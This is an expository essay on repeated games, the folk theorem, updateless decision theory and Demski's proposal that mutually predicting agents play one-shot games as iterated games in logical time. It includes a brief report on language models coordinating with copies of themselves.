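# Games between mutually simulating agents viewed as iterated games in logical time

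## One-shot games, repeated games and players who predict each other

Game theory studies decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. A game consists of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. In a one-shot game, the players move once, simultaneously, and never meet again. In a repeated game, they play the same game round after round and see what happened earlier, so they can reward and punish each other.

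Some players can predict each other's reasoning, as two programs might by running each other's code. Their games are not clearly one-shot or repeated. In 2018 the AI researcher Abram Demski proposed that mutual prediction turns even a one-shot game into a repeated one. Whether that would help players cooperate depends on what effect repetition has in ordinary game theory, and under what conditions.

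### Two games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player either cooperates or defects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story of two prisoners in separate cells. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both keep silent than if both confess. Each entry in the table gives Row's payoff first.

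| Prisoner's Dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each wants to go straight, but only if the other swerves.

| Chicken | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Row goes straight | 3, 0 | −10, −10 |

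### Equilibrium in a single round

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other players do. In the Dilemma, if Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So defecting is Row's best response either way, and the same is true for Column.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the rest. The Dilemma has exactly one, mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although mutual cooperation would give each 3. Letting the players randomise adds no equilibria, since any chance of cooperating lowers a player's expected payoff whatever the other does. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each driver swerves with probability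 5/6, so they crash one time in 36. Against such an opponent, swerving and going straight both give an average payoff of 5/6, so neither driver has a reason to change.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, considered the usual argument for expecting players to reach a Nash equilibrium circular, because Row plays her part only if she believes Column will play his, and Column plays his only if he believes Row will play hers. He argued that correlated equilibrium is the right notion for players who merely have beliefs about each other. Suppose a random device picks a combination of moves and privately gives each player their part as a suggestion. The suggestions form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

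A traffic light works this way. In Chicken, a coin toss that both drivers see can settle who goes straight. Each driver then gets 1.5 on average, compared with 5/6 if they randomise separately, and neither gains by disobeying. The coin toss only averages two Nash equilibria. Aumann also gave a version of Chicken, with different payoffs, in which private suggestions do better than any such average, because a driver told to swerve cannot tell whether the other was told the same.

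Correlated equilibrium does not allow cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player told to cooperate gains 2 by defecting if the other player cooperates, and 1 if the other defects. Neither player would ever follow a suggestion to cooperate, so mutual defection is also the only correlated equilibrium.

Aumann proved that if players start from the same prior probabilities and each always maximises expected payoff given what he or she knows, their play forms a correlated equilibrium. Two such players therefore defect in the Dilemma however accurately they predict each other's moves. Even if Row is certain that Column will cooperate, she gets 2 more by defecting. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* that the standard account of correlated equilibrium leaves out any effect of one player's act on what the other does.

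### The chance of another round

Repetition supplies that effect. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability p, and otherwise stops for good. This p is the continuation probability. At p = 0.9 the players can expect ten rounds on average, but they never know of any round that it is the last. The first round certainly happens, the second happens with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on. A plan that pays u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on in successive rounds is therefore worth

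u₁ + p·u₂ + p²·u₃ + …

A player who is sure to play forever might value a payoff in each round at only p times the same payoff one round earlier. That player computes the same sum, which is why game theorists treat a continuation probability and a discount on the future as interchangeable. Kovarik and colleagues note that the two games have the same expected payoffs but differ in the spread of actual results, since a game of random length may stop after one round or after a hundred. Multiplying the sum by 1 − p gives an average per round, in the same units as the one-shot tables.

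A player who follows grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for ever. If both players follow it, each collects 3 a round, worth 3/(1 − p) in total. A player who breaks away gets 5 at once and, since the other will never cooperate again, at best 1 in every later round, which makes 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p)

Multiplying by 1 − p gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, or p ≥ 1/2. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham work through the same table in *Discounted Repeated Games*, then raise the lone defector's payoff from 5 to 10, which increases the threshold to 7/9.

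Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy in which a player cooperates first, then copies the other player's previous move. The opponent of a tit-for-tat player always faces one of two situations, because that player is about to either cooperate or defect. At least one best reply makes the same move each time a situation recurs, so there are only three plans to compare.

| Row's plan against tit-for-tat | Row's payoffs by round | Average per round | Always cooperating is at least as good when |
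|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 3 | – |
| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 5 − 4p | p ≥ 1/2 |
| Defect and cooperate by turns | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 5/(1 + p) | p ≥ 2/3 |

The deviation that sets the threshold for tit-for-tat is to defect once and then return to cooperating. Row gets 5 in the first round and 0 in the second, when Column retaliates, and then mutual cooperation resumes. Cooperating throughout would have brought her 3 + 3p over the same two rounds, so she keeps cooperating only if 3 + 3p ≥ 5, that is, if p ≥ 2/3. The plan in the table's last row repeats this deviation, so it has the same threshold. Grim trigger's harsher threat can sustain cooperation among less patient players. At p = 0.6, for example, it still does, but tit-for-tat does not, because defecting once brings Row 5 and cooperating brings her 4.8.

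Game theorists test whether a player would actually carry out the threat by asking for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies remain best responses after every possible history, including histories that the strategies themselves would never produce. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, shows that grim trigger, as defined above, fails this test because it requires a player who has just defected against a cooperator to go back to cooperating, even though the other player will now defect permanently. If a player's own defections also set off the trigger, this problem disappears and the threshold is unchanged.

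When p is above 2/3, Row loses by defecting against tit-for-tat, but for the same reason Column loses by retaliating. Column would do better to overlook one defection than to start an endless exchange of them. Occasional mistakes also lower the payoffs of two tit-for-tat players, which drift towards the plain average of the four payoffs, 2.25 here, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Tit-for-tat became famous largely because it won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the second in a field of sixty-three. In a close replication about twenty years later, it finished fourteenth out of fifty.

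### A known last round

Suppose now that both players know there will be exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 there are no later rounds to affect, so both defect, as they would in the one-shot game. In round 99 both know that nothing they do will change round 100, so they defect there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round 98 and so on back to the first. The result does not depend on requiring subgame perfection. Slantchev shows that in every Nash equilibrium of the finite Dilemma, the players end up defecting in every round.

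The players need not know the exact length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Kavka with observing that an upper bound is enough if it is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on). Both players would defect if play reached the bound, and the unravelling would start from there. A falling continuation probability also leads to unravelling if the players can work out in advance the round after which it stays too low to deter defection.

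People do not play like this. In long games of fixed length, they behave much as they do in games of indefinite length, except in the last few rounds. One response is that backward induction requires an implausible degree of certainty. If Row thinks there is a small chance that Column does not always defect, she can do better by cooperating for a long while. The argument also requires Row to expect defection in round 99 from someone who has cooperated in all 98 previous rounds. These seem like good reasons to doubt that the argument predicts human behaviour, but they are weaker objections when the players can verify how each other reasons.

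The unravelling also happens only in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, whose single round has just one equilibrium. Chicken has several, so the players can choose which one to play in the last round based on earlier behaviour. For example, a driver who misbehaved earlier has to swerve in the last round. Kovarik and colleagues note that in some games, even a fixed number of rounds makes more cooperative outcomes possible.

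### The folk theorem

Grim trigger supports one good outcome in one game. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, extends this to nearly all other outcomes and games, under two conditions.

The payoffs must be feasible, meaning that they are a weighted average of the cells in the payoff table. Players can reach such averages by taking turns or by tossing a coin. And each player must get more than his or her minmax value, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who foresees their strategies and replies as well as possible. In symbols, player i's minmax value is

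min over the others' strategies of (max over i's own strategies of i's payoff)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting, even if the other player is certain to defect. In Chicken, the guaranteed payoff is 0, because a player can swerve if the other driver goes straight.

Now take any feasible combination of payoffs that gives every player strictly more than the minmax value. The theorem guarantees some number p₀ below 1 such that, for every continuation probability from p₀ up to but not including 1, the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with exactly those payoffs per round. The proof that Slantchev gives generalises grim trigger. Everyone follows the agreed pattern, and if one player departs from it, the rest hold that player to the minmax value for ever. With v for the player's agreed payoff, departing does not pay as long as

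(1 − p) × (best payoff from one round) + p × (minmax value) < v

Substituting 5, 1 and 3 in that order gives p > 1/2, which matches the grim-trigger threshold except at exactly 1/2. The punishment is believable in both games above because mutual defection, or one driver going straight while the other swerves, is already an equilibrium of the single round.

The theorem covers bad outcomes as well as good ones. Suppose that in every five rounds of the Dilemma, both players cooperate in two, and in the other three Row cooperates while Column defects. Row averages 1.2 a round and Column 4.2. If any deviation leads to permanent mutual defection, which gives Row only 1 a round, Row can't gain by deviating when p is high enough, so this too is an equilibrium. Defecting in every round is still an equilibrium at any p.

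### Acts, policies and updateless agents

Grim trigger works mostly because it specifies moves for circumstances that never arise. An agent that adopts it is choosing a policy, which is a rule that assigns a move to each thing the agent might learn, rather than an act, which is a single move.

Chicken shows why the difference can matter. Suppose Row will learn Column's move before she makes her own, and Column knows how Row decides. If Row chooses her act after learning Column's move, she swerves whenever Column goes straight, because 0 is better than −10. Column foresees this, goes straight and gets 3. If Row instead settles beforehand on the policy of going straight whatever she learns, Column's best response is to swerve, and Row gets the 3. Her policy would give her −10 if Column went straight, and it works only because Column believes she would follow it even then.

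The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the concern that, even when players' intentions are visible to others, an intention is poor evidence of what a player will do once they would benefit from ignoring it. Such players may do better if they can form irrevocable protocols for action than if they follow whatever they intend when the time comes to act.

An updateless agent behaves as though it had such a protocol. It follows the policy that looked best before it learned what it now knows, even when what it has learned makes one of the policy's instructions look bad. The idea comes from updateless decision theory (UDT). Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* distinguishes several versions. An agent running UDT 1.0 evaluates acts one at a time, using its original beliefs to judge how good it would be to respond to a given observation with a given act. An agent running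 UDT 1.1 uses those beliefs to pick the best whole policy and then follows it.

The two versions often agree, but they can differ when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose two copies of the agent, which have different information, can each catch a hare alone or hunt a stag, which takes both of them. If each copy chooses only its own move and expects the other to hunt a hare, both hunt hares, whereas an agent that chooses both moves together chooses the stag.

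The phrase "before it learned" is clear enough when learning means observing something, such as the other driver's move. But an agent also learns by computing, for instance by working out what another program will do, and Demski counts thinking longer as a kind of updating. He regards this as an unsolved problem for UDT. An agent that fixes its policy after very little thought has to rely on poor beliefs, but thinking longer first would mean it had already updated.

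## Logical time: ordering computations by what depends on what

If computing counts as learning, an agent that fixes its policy "before it learns" has to fix it before certain computations. Clock time can't be used for this ordering, since a fast machine may finish a long calculation before a slow one finishes a short one. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) proposes an informal order called logical time, in which one computation is later than another if its result depends on the other's. The term came up on a conference call, and Demski doesn't remember who used it first.

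His first example is a chess player who considers moving her bishop. She plays out the game in her head, loses after several moves, and decides not to move the bishop. The imagined game is never played on the board, but it has definite moves and a definite result, and her real move depends on that result. So the real game is later in logical time than the imagined one.

In that example the clock gives the same order. It does not in Parfit's hitchhiker, a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller stranded in the desert meets a driver who will take him to town only if he expects the traveller to pay on arrival, when paying will no longer bring the traveller any benefit. In Demski's version the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions, who reads the traveller's face to judge whether he will pay. Ekman can do this because he has seen many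 other people whose reasoning resembles the traveller's. Demski traces the resemblance to a general fact about how faces go with behaviour, which he places much earlier in logical time. Ekman's judgement and the traveller's decision both depend on this fact, so the judgement can match a decision that the traveller has yet to make. (A traveller whom Ekman has already caught lying also has to show that he has changed.)

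In this picture, to predict something is to try to be later than it in logical time. Two agents who predict each other are therefore competing to be later, although in Chicken a driver may do better by being earlier.

### Past, future and neither

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already described a similar order as a graph. Its nodes are the agent and the facts, and an arrow runs from each node to every node that directly depends on it. A fact is in the agent's past if a path of arrows leads from the fact to the agent, and in the agent's future if a path leads from the agent to the fact. All other facts are space-like separated from the agent, a term Garrabrant borrowed from relativity theory, where it describes two events too far apart for a signal to pass between them. Someone working out every fact in the graph could work out such a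 fact either before or after the agent's decision, because neither affects the other.

Roughly speaking, an agent observes its past and controls its future, sometimes without wanting to. For example, it controls whether the sentence "You assign this sentence a probability below 1/2" is true. Garrabrant concluded that the usual arguments for Bayesian probability do not cover an agent's future, because they assume that believing something does not affect whether it is true. That assumption can fail when players predict each other. If Column's move depends on Row's reasoning, Row's estimate of that move can change it.

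One reader objected that people are often ignorant of the past. For example, someone who sees a coin land under a hand knows that it has landed but not which way up. Garrabrant had suggested splitting a fact like this into an observed part, which is in the past, and an unobserved part, which is space-like separated. In reply, he conceded that the split is not always clean. Suppose someone picks a coin's bias at random and tosses the coin many times. An observer who sees some of the tosses still doesn't know the bias, but the bias has to come before the tosses in the graph.

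The same reader pointed out that most of the future, such as the date when the Sun will engulf the Earth, doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. That is true of the chronological future, but in Garrabrant's sense that date is not in anyone's future. The reader also thought Bayesian probability could handle belief-dependent facts by modelling the believer. An outside observer could do that, but it is less clear that the agent could, because its model of itself would have to include the modelling.

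### The order of proof

Demski also gives a model in which the order is exact. A theorem prover works through all theorems in a fixed sequence, for instance from shortest proof to longest. A fact's place in logical time is the point at which the prover reaches it.

The model has a second dimension, the strength of the logic. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The usual axioms of set theory, ZFC, are stronger, and they prove that PA is sound, meaning that it proves nothing false. The same fact can have a much shorter proof in a stronger logic, so a predictor that uses a stronger logic may reach a conclusion early that an agent with a weaker one reaches only after a long search.

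This can hurt the agent, as a variant of Newcomb's problem shows. In the original problem, an agent may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Gary Drescher proposed the variant in 2010 and called it Agent Simulates Predictor. Here the predictor has little computing power and relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides, while the agent can run the predictor's entire computation. The agent does so and learns what is in the closed box. It then regards the contents as fixed and takes both boxes to get the extra $1,000. The predictor can work out that the agent will reason this way, so it leaves the closed box empty.

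Vladimir Slepnev turned the variant into a formal problem about proofs. *Agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* (2015) compares a version of this problem with one that goes well. In both versions, the agent goes through the payoffs $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0 in that order, looking for a proof that one of its options leads to that payoff. It takes the first option for which it finds such a proof. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the closed box only if it proves that the agent will take that box alone.

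| Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proofs in PA | ZFC proofs up to a length N | Closed box only | $1,000,000 |
| ZFC proofs up to a length N | All proofs in PA | Both boxes | $1,000 |

(No ordinary computer could search all the proofs in PA, so the model assumes an oracle that reports the outcome.)

The agent in the table's first row does well because ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box exactly when PA proves that it does. If PA proves that the agent takes one box, then it does, because PA is sound. If the agent takes one box, then PA proves it, because the agent's search is finite and a PA proof can retrace it step by step. The agent can therefore prove that the closed box is full if and only if it takes that box alone. It finds no proof that any action leads to $1,001,000, but it finds a proof that taking only the closed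 box leads to $1,000,000.

The other agent can only use PA, but it has unlimited time. The predictor's search is finite, so the agent can retrace it in PA and prove whether the closed box is full. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and takes both. If it is empty, the best result the agent can prove for any option is $1,000, again for taking both. The agent therefore takes both in either case. The predictor can quickly prove this in ZFC, so it leaves the box empty. The predictor needs ZFC to rule out that the agent will find a spurious proof in favour of one box. That requires the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove.

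According to Demski, the agent is later than the predictor in proof length but earlier in logical strength. The agent can see only the difference in length from within its own logic, so it treats the prediction as part of its past. An outside observer can see that the prediction depends on how the agent decides, and that the agent would do better if it acted as though it controlled the prediction.

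A comment on the 2015 post notes that the agent's logic cannot establish that the predictor's logic is consistent, so one could argue that the agent is right to take both boxes. The commenter was still worried that PA proves that taking one box leads to $0 without also proving that it leads to $1,000,000. Proving both or neither would be less troubling. Slepnev's readers also complained that the predictor's extra axiom gives it an unfair advantage. If the agent and predictor each had the consistency of the other's logic as an axiom, both logics would be inconsistent.

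### Logical inductors

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes longer. Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical statements, because a statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of any true claim about a digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2.

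Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Every day a market maker offers to buy or sell shares at prices equal to its current probabilities, while a theorem prover slowly extends a list of proved statements. The prices count as a logical inductor if no trader who can calculate its trades efficiently (on day n, in time polynomial in n) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. They state a theorem that, for any theorem prover, some algorithm can compute such prices.

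If the prices ignored a pattern that an efficient trader could detect, the trader could profit from it for ever. So the inductor has to learn such patterns, often long before the proofs arrive. Take a series of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that are quick to write down but slow to prove. *Logical Induction* (2016) contains a proof that

ℙₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows,

where ℙₙ(φₙ) is the probability that the inductor gives to the nth theorem on day n. This holds even if the prover won't reach that theorem until vastly later. If the price kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof, and make at least 10 cents without limit.

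An inductor can come to trust stronger logics in the same way. Suppose its prover uses only PA. If ZFC is consistent, the inductor learns to assign a probability close to 1, by day n, to the claim that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction shorter than f(n) symbols, where f can be any computable function, however fast it grows. The inductor never becomes certain that ZFC is consistent, but this limited trust covers predictions about programs that halt. If ZFC proved that such a program outputs 1 when it outputs 2, retracing the program's run would give a finite proof of a contradiction.

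This is why Demski says that logical induction merges the two dimensions. He writes in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) that an inductor with enough processing power learns to trust the outputs of stronger proof systems, so extra computing time can substitute for extra axioms. This claim is only about the long run, however. *Logical Induction* sets no limit on how long the learning takes, so two agents may still differ in both dimensions at any given time.

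The merger doesn't solve Drescher's problem either. Demski restates it with a predictor that runs an inductor for a short time and an agent that runs one for much longer. The predictor might fill the closed box if it assigns at least 95% probability to the agent taking only that box. If the agent settles into consistent behavior, the predictor eventually gets it right every time. But the agent can still calculate exactly what the predictor will do, and if it waits for that result before choosing, it will take both boxes as before. Demski proposes that the agent choose its policy early, when it doesn't yet know the prediction and still expects the prediction to vary with the policy. He calls this a dirty trick because the theory has no rule for how early the agent should choose.

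### Can each agent be later than the other?

If two agents' results depend on each other, each agent is later than the other in logical time. The agents can't fully simulate each other, because each simulation would contain another and neither would finish. But logical inductors can predict each other from what similar agents do in similar situations. Once a powerful agent settles into a reliable pattern of decisions, an inductor that has run for far less time can learn to forecast them. Two agents can therefore each forecast the other well, so their order in logical time appears circular.

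Demski thinks the forecast still comes slightly before the late agent's decision, since the decision always adds a little information beyond what the forecast gives. An early predictor has to give up some accuracy, because any method other than running the computation has some chance of failing. He extends this argument to predictors that rely on proof, since a stronger logic might turn out to be inconsistent.

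The extension seems weaker than the original point. If ZFC is sound, the predictor in the table's second row makes no errors, and the agent's choice adds nothing to what the predictor has proved. The risk of having chosen bad axioms may still justify some doubt on the predictor's part, but it isn't obvious that doubt alone establishes an order between two matching results.

Garrabrant later reached a similar view by a different route. In a 2021 interview, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he told Daniel Filan that many apparent loops come from confusing a thing with a less detailed copy of it. A player's forecast of a game influences her move, and her move influences the game. This looks circular only if the forecast and the game are treated as the same thing. Garrabrant's rule is that a coarse description of something is never later than a more detailed one.

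Garrabrant treats the ordinary Newcomb problem as a simpler case. If the predictor is perfect and the agent cannot see inside it, the prediction and the choice are a single fact at one point in logical time. The problem feels like a loop only because physical time and logical time seem to run in opposite directions. Loops become a real difficulty when the agent can also examine the prediction, because it could then do the opposite. Garrabrant argues that such a prediction must leave something out, since a complete record of the agent's computation cannot fit inside that computation. He was looking for a new theory partly because Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, the standard tool for such questions, work poorly when some variables are coarse copies of others.

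*Logical Induction* includes a small, solvable case of this difficulty, in which a sentence is true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below 80% on day n. Confidence in the sentence therefore makes it false. As n grows, the inductor's probability on day n approaches 80%, so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be above or below 80%.

The circle can also break because one agent is stronger. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* describes an inductor playing this game against a much more powerful one. The more powerful inductor can use simulation to find which action the weaker one will value most, so it comes later in logical time.

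### Strategic time

*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) orders decisions by the flow of information between them, and allows loops in that order. Any two decisions can be related in four ways. Neither player may be able to take account of the other's decision, which is all that game theorists mean by "simultaneous". The first player may be able to respond to the second, or the second to the first. Or each may try to respond to the other, which makes a strategic time loop.

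Loops arise when each player hands the decision to a program that can read the other player's program. Some loops are stable. FairBot, for example, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, and two copies of it cooperate with each other. Other loops are unstable, such as the one between two copies of ContrarianBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate and otherwise cooperates. A proof that ContrarianBot cooperates with its copy would make it defect, so a sound proof system can't contain one. ContrarianBot therefore finds no proof and cooperates, so the statement that it cooperates is true but unprovable in its own system.

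Demski and StrivingForLegibility disagree about Nash equilibrium. Demski says the concept amounts to letting each player come after the other, and he leaves open whether this is a flaw. StrivingForLegibility sees no loop, because two moves can be best responses to each other without either player having learned the other's move. That seems right as a reading of the definition. Demski's description fits better as an account of how players could come to expect an equilibrium, and Aumann found the usual argument for that expectation circular.

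The two accounts are closer on what happens inside a loop. StrivingForLegibility notes that compositional game theory, which builds large games out of small ones, has no way to draw such a loop directly. One would have to add a component that searches for proofs or makes predictions, and let each player respond to its output. That output only sometimes matches what the other player does, so the component is like Demski's fallible early predictor. Garrabrant makes a similar point about two FairBots. He would like to say that an abstract proof of cooperation comes first and the programs' actual runs come after.

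### What a usable order would need

Demski offers logical time as an intuition pump rather than a theory. He asks readers not to take it too seriously and says that it adds nothing formal to the idea of logical causality. Logical causality concerns what would follow if some mathematical fact, such as a program's output, were different. This is hard to make sense of, because a program that outputs 1 could not have output 2 without being a different program. Without an agreed account of what would follow in such cases, there is no agreed way to decide which computations are later than others.

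The order of proof avoids the problem, but it places every theorem before or after every other, even when the two are unrelated. A theorem's position in the sequence therefore doesn't show whether later theorems depend on it. A better order would leave many pairs unranked, as Garrabrant's graph does. Programmers of distributed systems already work with this kind of order. When two processes run in parallel on different machines, each has its own sequence of steps, but there is often no definite order between a step of one and a step of the other.

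Agents would also need a way to learn the order, and Garrabrant has said that nobody understands where logical time comes from or how to learn it. StrivingForLegibility's *Logical Line-Of-Sight Makes Games Sequential or Loopy* (2024) describes agents that adjust their behaviour in one situation to how they behave in others. A player who wants to respond to an opponent's earlier defection in this way has to identify an earlier version of the game, and the opponent also has to recognise it as earlier. An early commenter on Demski's proposal asked when two agents would have any incentive to use compatible orders, and noted that they might not be able to.

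## The argument that a single game is already a repeated one

Demski argues that players who predict each other can use rewards and punishments even if they meet only once, because predicting gives each a record of the other's past behavior. He makes the argument in a few sentences, which the steps below spell out. He leaves the fourth step implicit.

1. An agent forecasts what will happen in a game by looking at similar games that are small enough for it to work through.
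2. These include the very same game, played by the same players after less thinking.
3. The agent's move depends on its forecast, and therefore on what the players did in the smaller cases.
4. The other player forecasts in the same way, so that player's move depends on what this agent did in them.
5. A strategy for a repeated game is a rule for responding to what the players did earlier. Both agents therefore have what they need to follow such a strategy, and can play tit-for-tat in a game that happens only once.

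The second step of the argument divides a single game into rounds. A stage is a point in an agent's deliberation at which it has a provisional decision that others may be able to predict. Each round is the play that would result if both players stopped deliberating at a given stage. Together, the rounds form an implicit repeated game, of which only the final round actually happens.

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, written the following year, Demski adds a reason to expect agents to reason like this. Most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium rely on them repeating the game, either in reality or in their imagination. Demski asks what would stop players who imagine repeating the game from taking advantage of the repetition. He accepts that agents can reach an equilibrium without learning, but finds the known ways of arranging this artificial.

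### Which steps depend on the agents

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) supports the claim that agents forecast a game from smaller cases, at least for humans. It compares people's predictions of the payoffs in 121 games with several models of how people make such predictions, and concludes that they imagine a few quick, shallow plays. This is close to what Demski describes, since quick imagined play involves less thought than real play. But a simple statistical model that uses only features of each game, without simulation, also accounts for some of the variation in people's judgements.

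For AI systems, the evidence is less direct. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested thirteen language models on one-shot games without communication, telling each model only that the other players were running the same model. In two-player games, two frontier models consistently scored above the Nash equilibrium, and in several types of game they came close to the best joint outcome. Most of the open-weight models gained only a little, and their gains varied sharply with the type of game. Results were much worse in team games with four or more agents, especially when each agent had many possible actions.

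Some models can coordinate with a copy of themselves, but they may not do it by looking at smaller cases. A model that knows its counterpart is identical can reason that both will make the same move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better. Kovarik and colleagues call this superrationality, following Douglas Hofstadter, and point out that neither player needs to observe the other's actions. The reasoning fails if the other player reasons differently. Tim Chan, who wrote *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (2025), warned in a comment on another experiment that a model may be exploited if it simply expects other models to reason as it does and cooperate.

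The claim that the other player's forecasts respond to one's own record is also empirical, and it could be false even if one's own forecasts work as Demski says. If Column never looks at Row's reasoning, Row may know everything about Column's provisional decisions and still be unable to influence them.

Counting the same game with less thinking as a similar, smaller game is mostly a conceptual step, and the similarity seems hard to deny. But the smaller game may not be a useful guide. Demski notes that logical induction guarantees essentially nothing about the quality of beliefs after a short time. The first few stages may be little better than noise, which an agent would have no reason to reward or punish.

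The last step is also conceptual, and it shows only that agents can use repeated-game strategies. They can play tit-for-tat, but they can also ignore the record and defect, and both are consistent with the folk theorem.

### Can an agent learn from the record without responding to it?

One way to resist the conclusion is to treat the smaller games purely as evidence. In a comment on Demski's post, the user migueltorrescosta proposed distinguishing repeated play with memory from repeated play without it. Players with memory can look up all previous games before each move, so they can follow strategies like tit-for-tat. Players without memory can't do this, but they still adjust their estimates of how likely each move is, so they could learn how best to play the one-shot game by repeating it.

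Demski replied by asking how anyone can learn without memory. He accepted that one can formally let the agent learn from earlier games while requiring that the strategies it learns not depend on them. But the agent itself still depends on those games, so a learning method with some strategy built in will do better than one without. In Chicken, for example, a learning method could keep going straight to find out whether this teaches the other player to swerve. Each move would look like a one-shot choice, but the learning method as a whole would amount to bullying the opponent. Demski also could not see what real situation the memoryless version was supposed to model.

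Another commenter, dranorter, thought the proposal was partly right. An agent can deliberately stay early in logical time, for instance by calculating exactly what its opponent will do but refusing to look at parts of the answer. If memory were also imperfect in a different way at every step, there would be no well-defined games and sessions, but dranorter thought this mess looked more like logical time than a tidy repeated game does.

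Demski also says that players can't escape by going up a level and repeating the repeated game, which only produces a longer repeated game. Making the other player forget each session wouldn't help, because an agent that remembers the sessions is still in the middle of a series, and one that doesn't cannot learn. A commenter, JenniferRM, suggested a way to go up a level. A player could list the plausible hunches either side might start from, imagine the repeated game that follows from each combination, and adopt the hunch that does best. People who play tit-for-tat because it won tournaments do something like this. The player then follows the hunch without further reflection, even though information about the opponent keeps arriving. JenniferRM did not think this was close to optimal. In the terms used earlier, it amounts to choosing a policy before play begins.

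Demski seems right that learning and strategy are hard to separate for an agent that chooses how to learn. But a designer can separate them by building a myopic agent, which counts only the payoff of its present decision and ignores the effect on what others learn. The agents based on logical induction that Demski discusses are myopic in this way. They learn from all the similar games they can examine but treat each decision as a one-shot choice, and they end up more or less in correlated equilibria, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Demski notes the odd result that these agents get a worse payoff for each decision because they care only about that payoff.

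### Two agents who copy each other

Copying is the simplest repeated-game strategy that stages make possible. Suppose that at every stage after the first, Row and Column each adopt the other's provisional decision from the previous stage. The table shows Row's decision first, with C for cooperating and D for defecting. Its last two rows use the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier.

| | Both start with C | Row starts with C, Column with D |
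|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | C, C | C, D |
| Stage 2 | C, C | D, C |
| Stage 3 | C, C | C, D |
| Stage 4 | C, C | D, C |
| Payoffs if both stop at an odd stage | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Payoffs if both stop at an even stage | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |

If both players start by cooperating, they cooperate at every stage, so it makes no difference when they stop. If both start by defecting, they likewise defect at every stage, and each gets 1. If they start with different moves, they swap moves at each stage. Row then gets 5 if both stop at stage 10 and 0 if both stop at stage 9, although the game and the players' rules are the same.

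Tit-for-tat avoids the swapping, at least when both players follow it, by requiring cooperation at the first stage. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a one-shot program that works similarly. It cooperates with some small probability and otherwise does whatever its opponent does against it.

Now suppose that both players start by cooperating, but Row thinks until stage 10, while Column stops at stage 3 and acts on its decision there. Column's stage 3 copies Row's stage 2, so Column cooperates. Nothing Row decides from stage 3 onwards can affect this. By stage 4 she can see Column's final move, and she has six more stages to notice that copying it would bring her 3 and defecting would bring her 5. Her best rule against a copier who stops at stage 3 is to cooperate through stage 2 and defect from then on.

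Column can protect itself only by using what it can work out by its third stage to predict what Row will do at her tenth. If it expects her to defect, it does better by defecting too, getting 1 instead of 0. Both players then get 1, so Row's extra thinking leaves her with 2 less. The agent in Drescher's Agent Simulates Predictor loses out in the same way.

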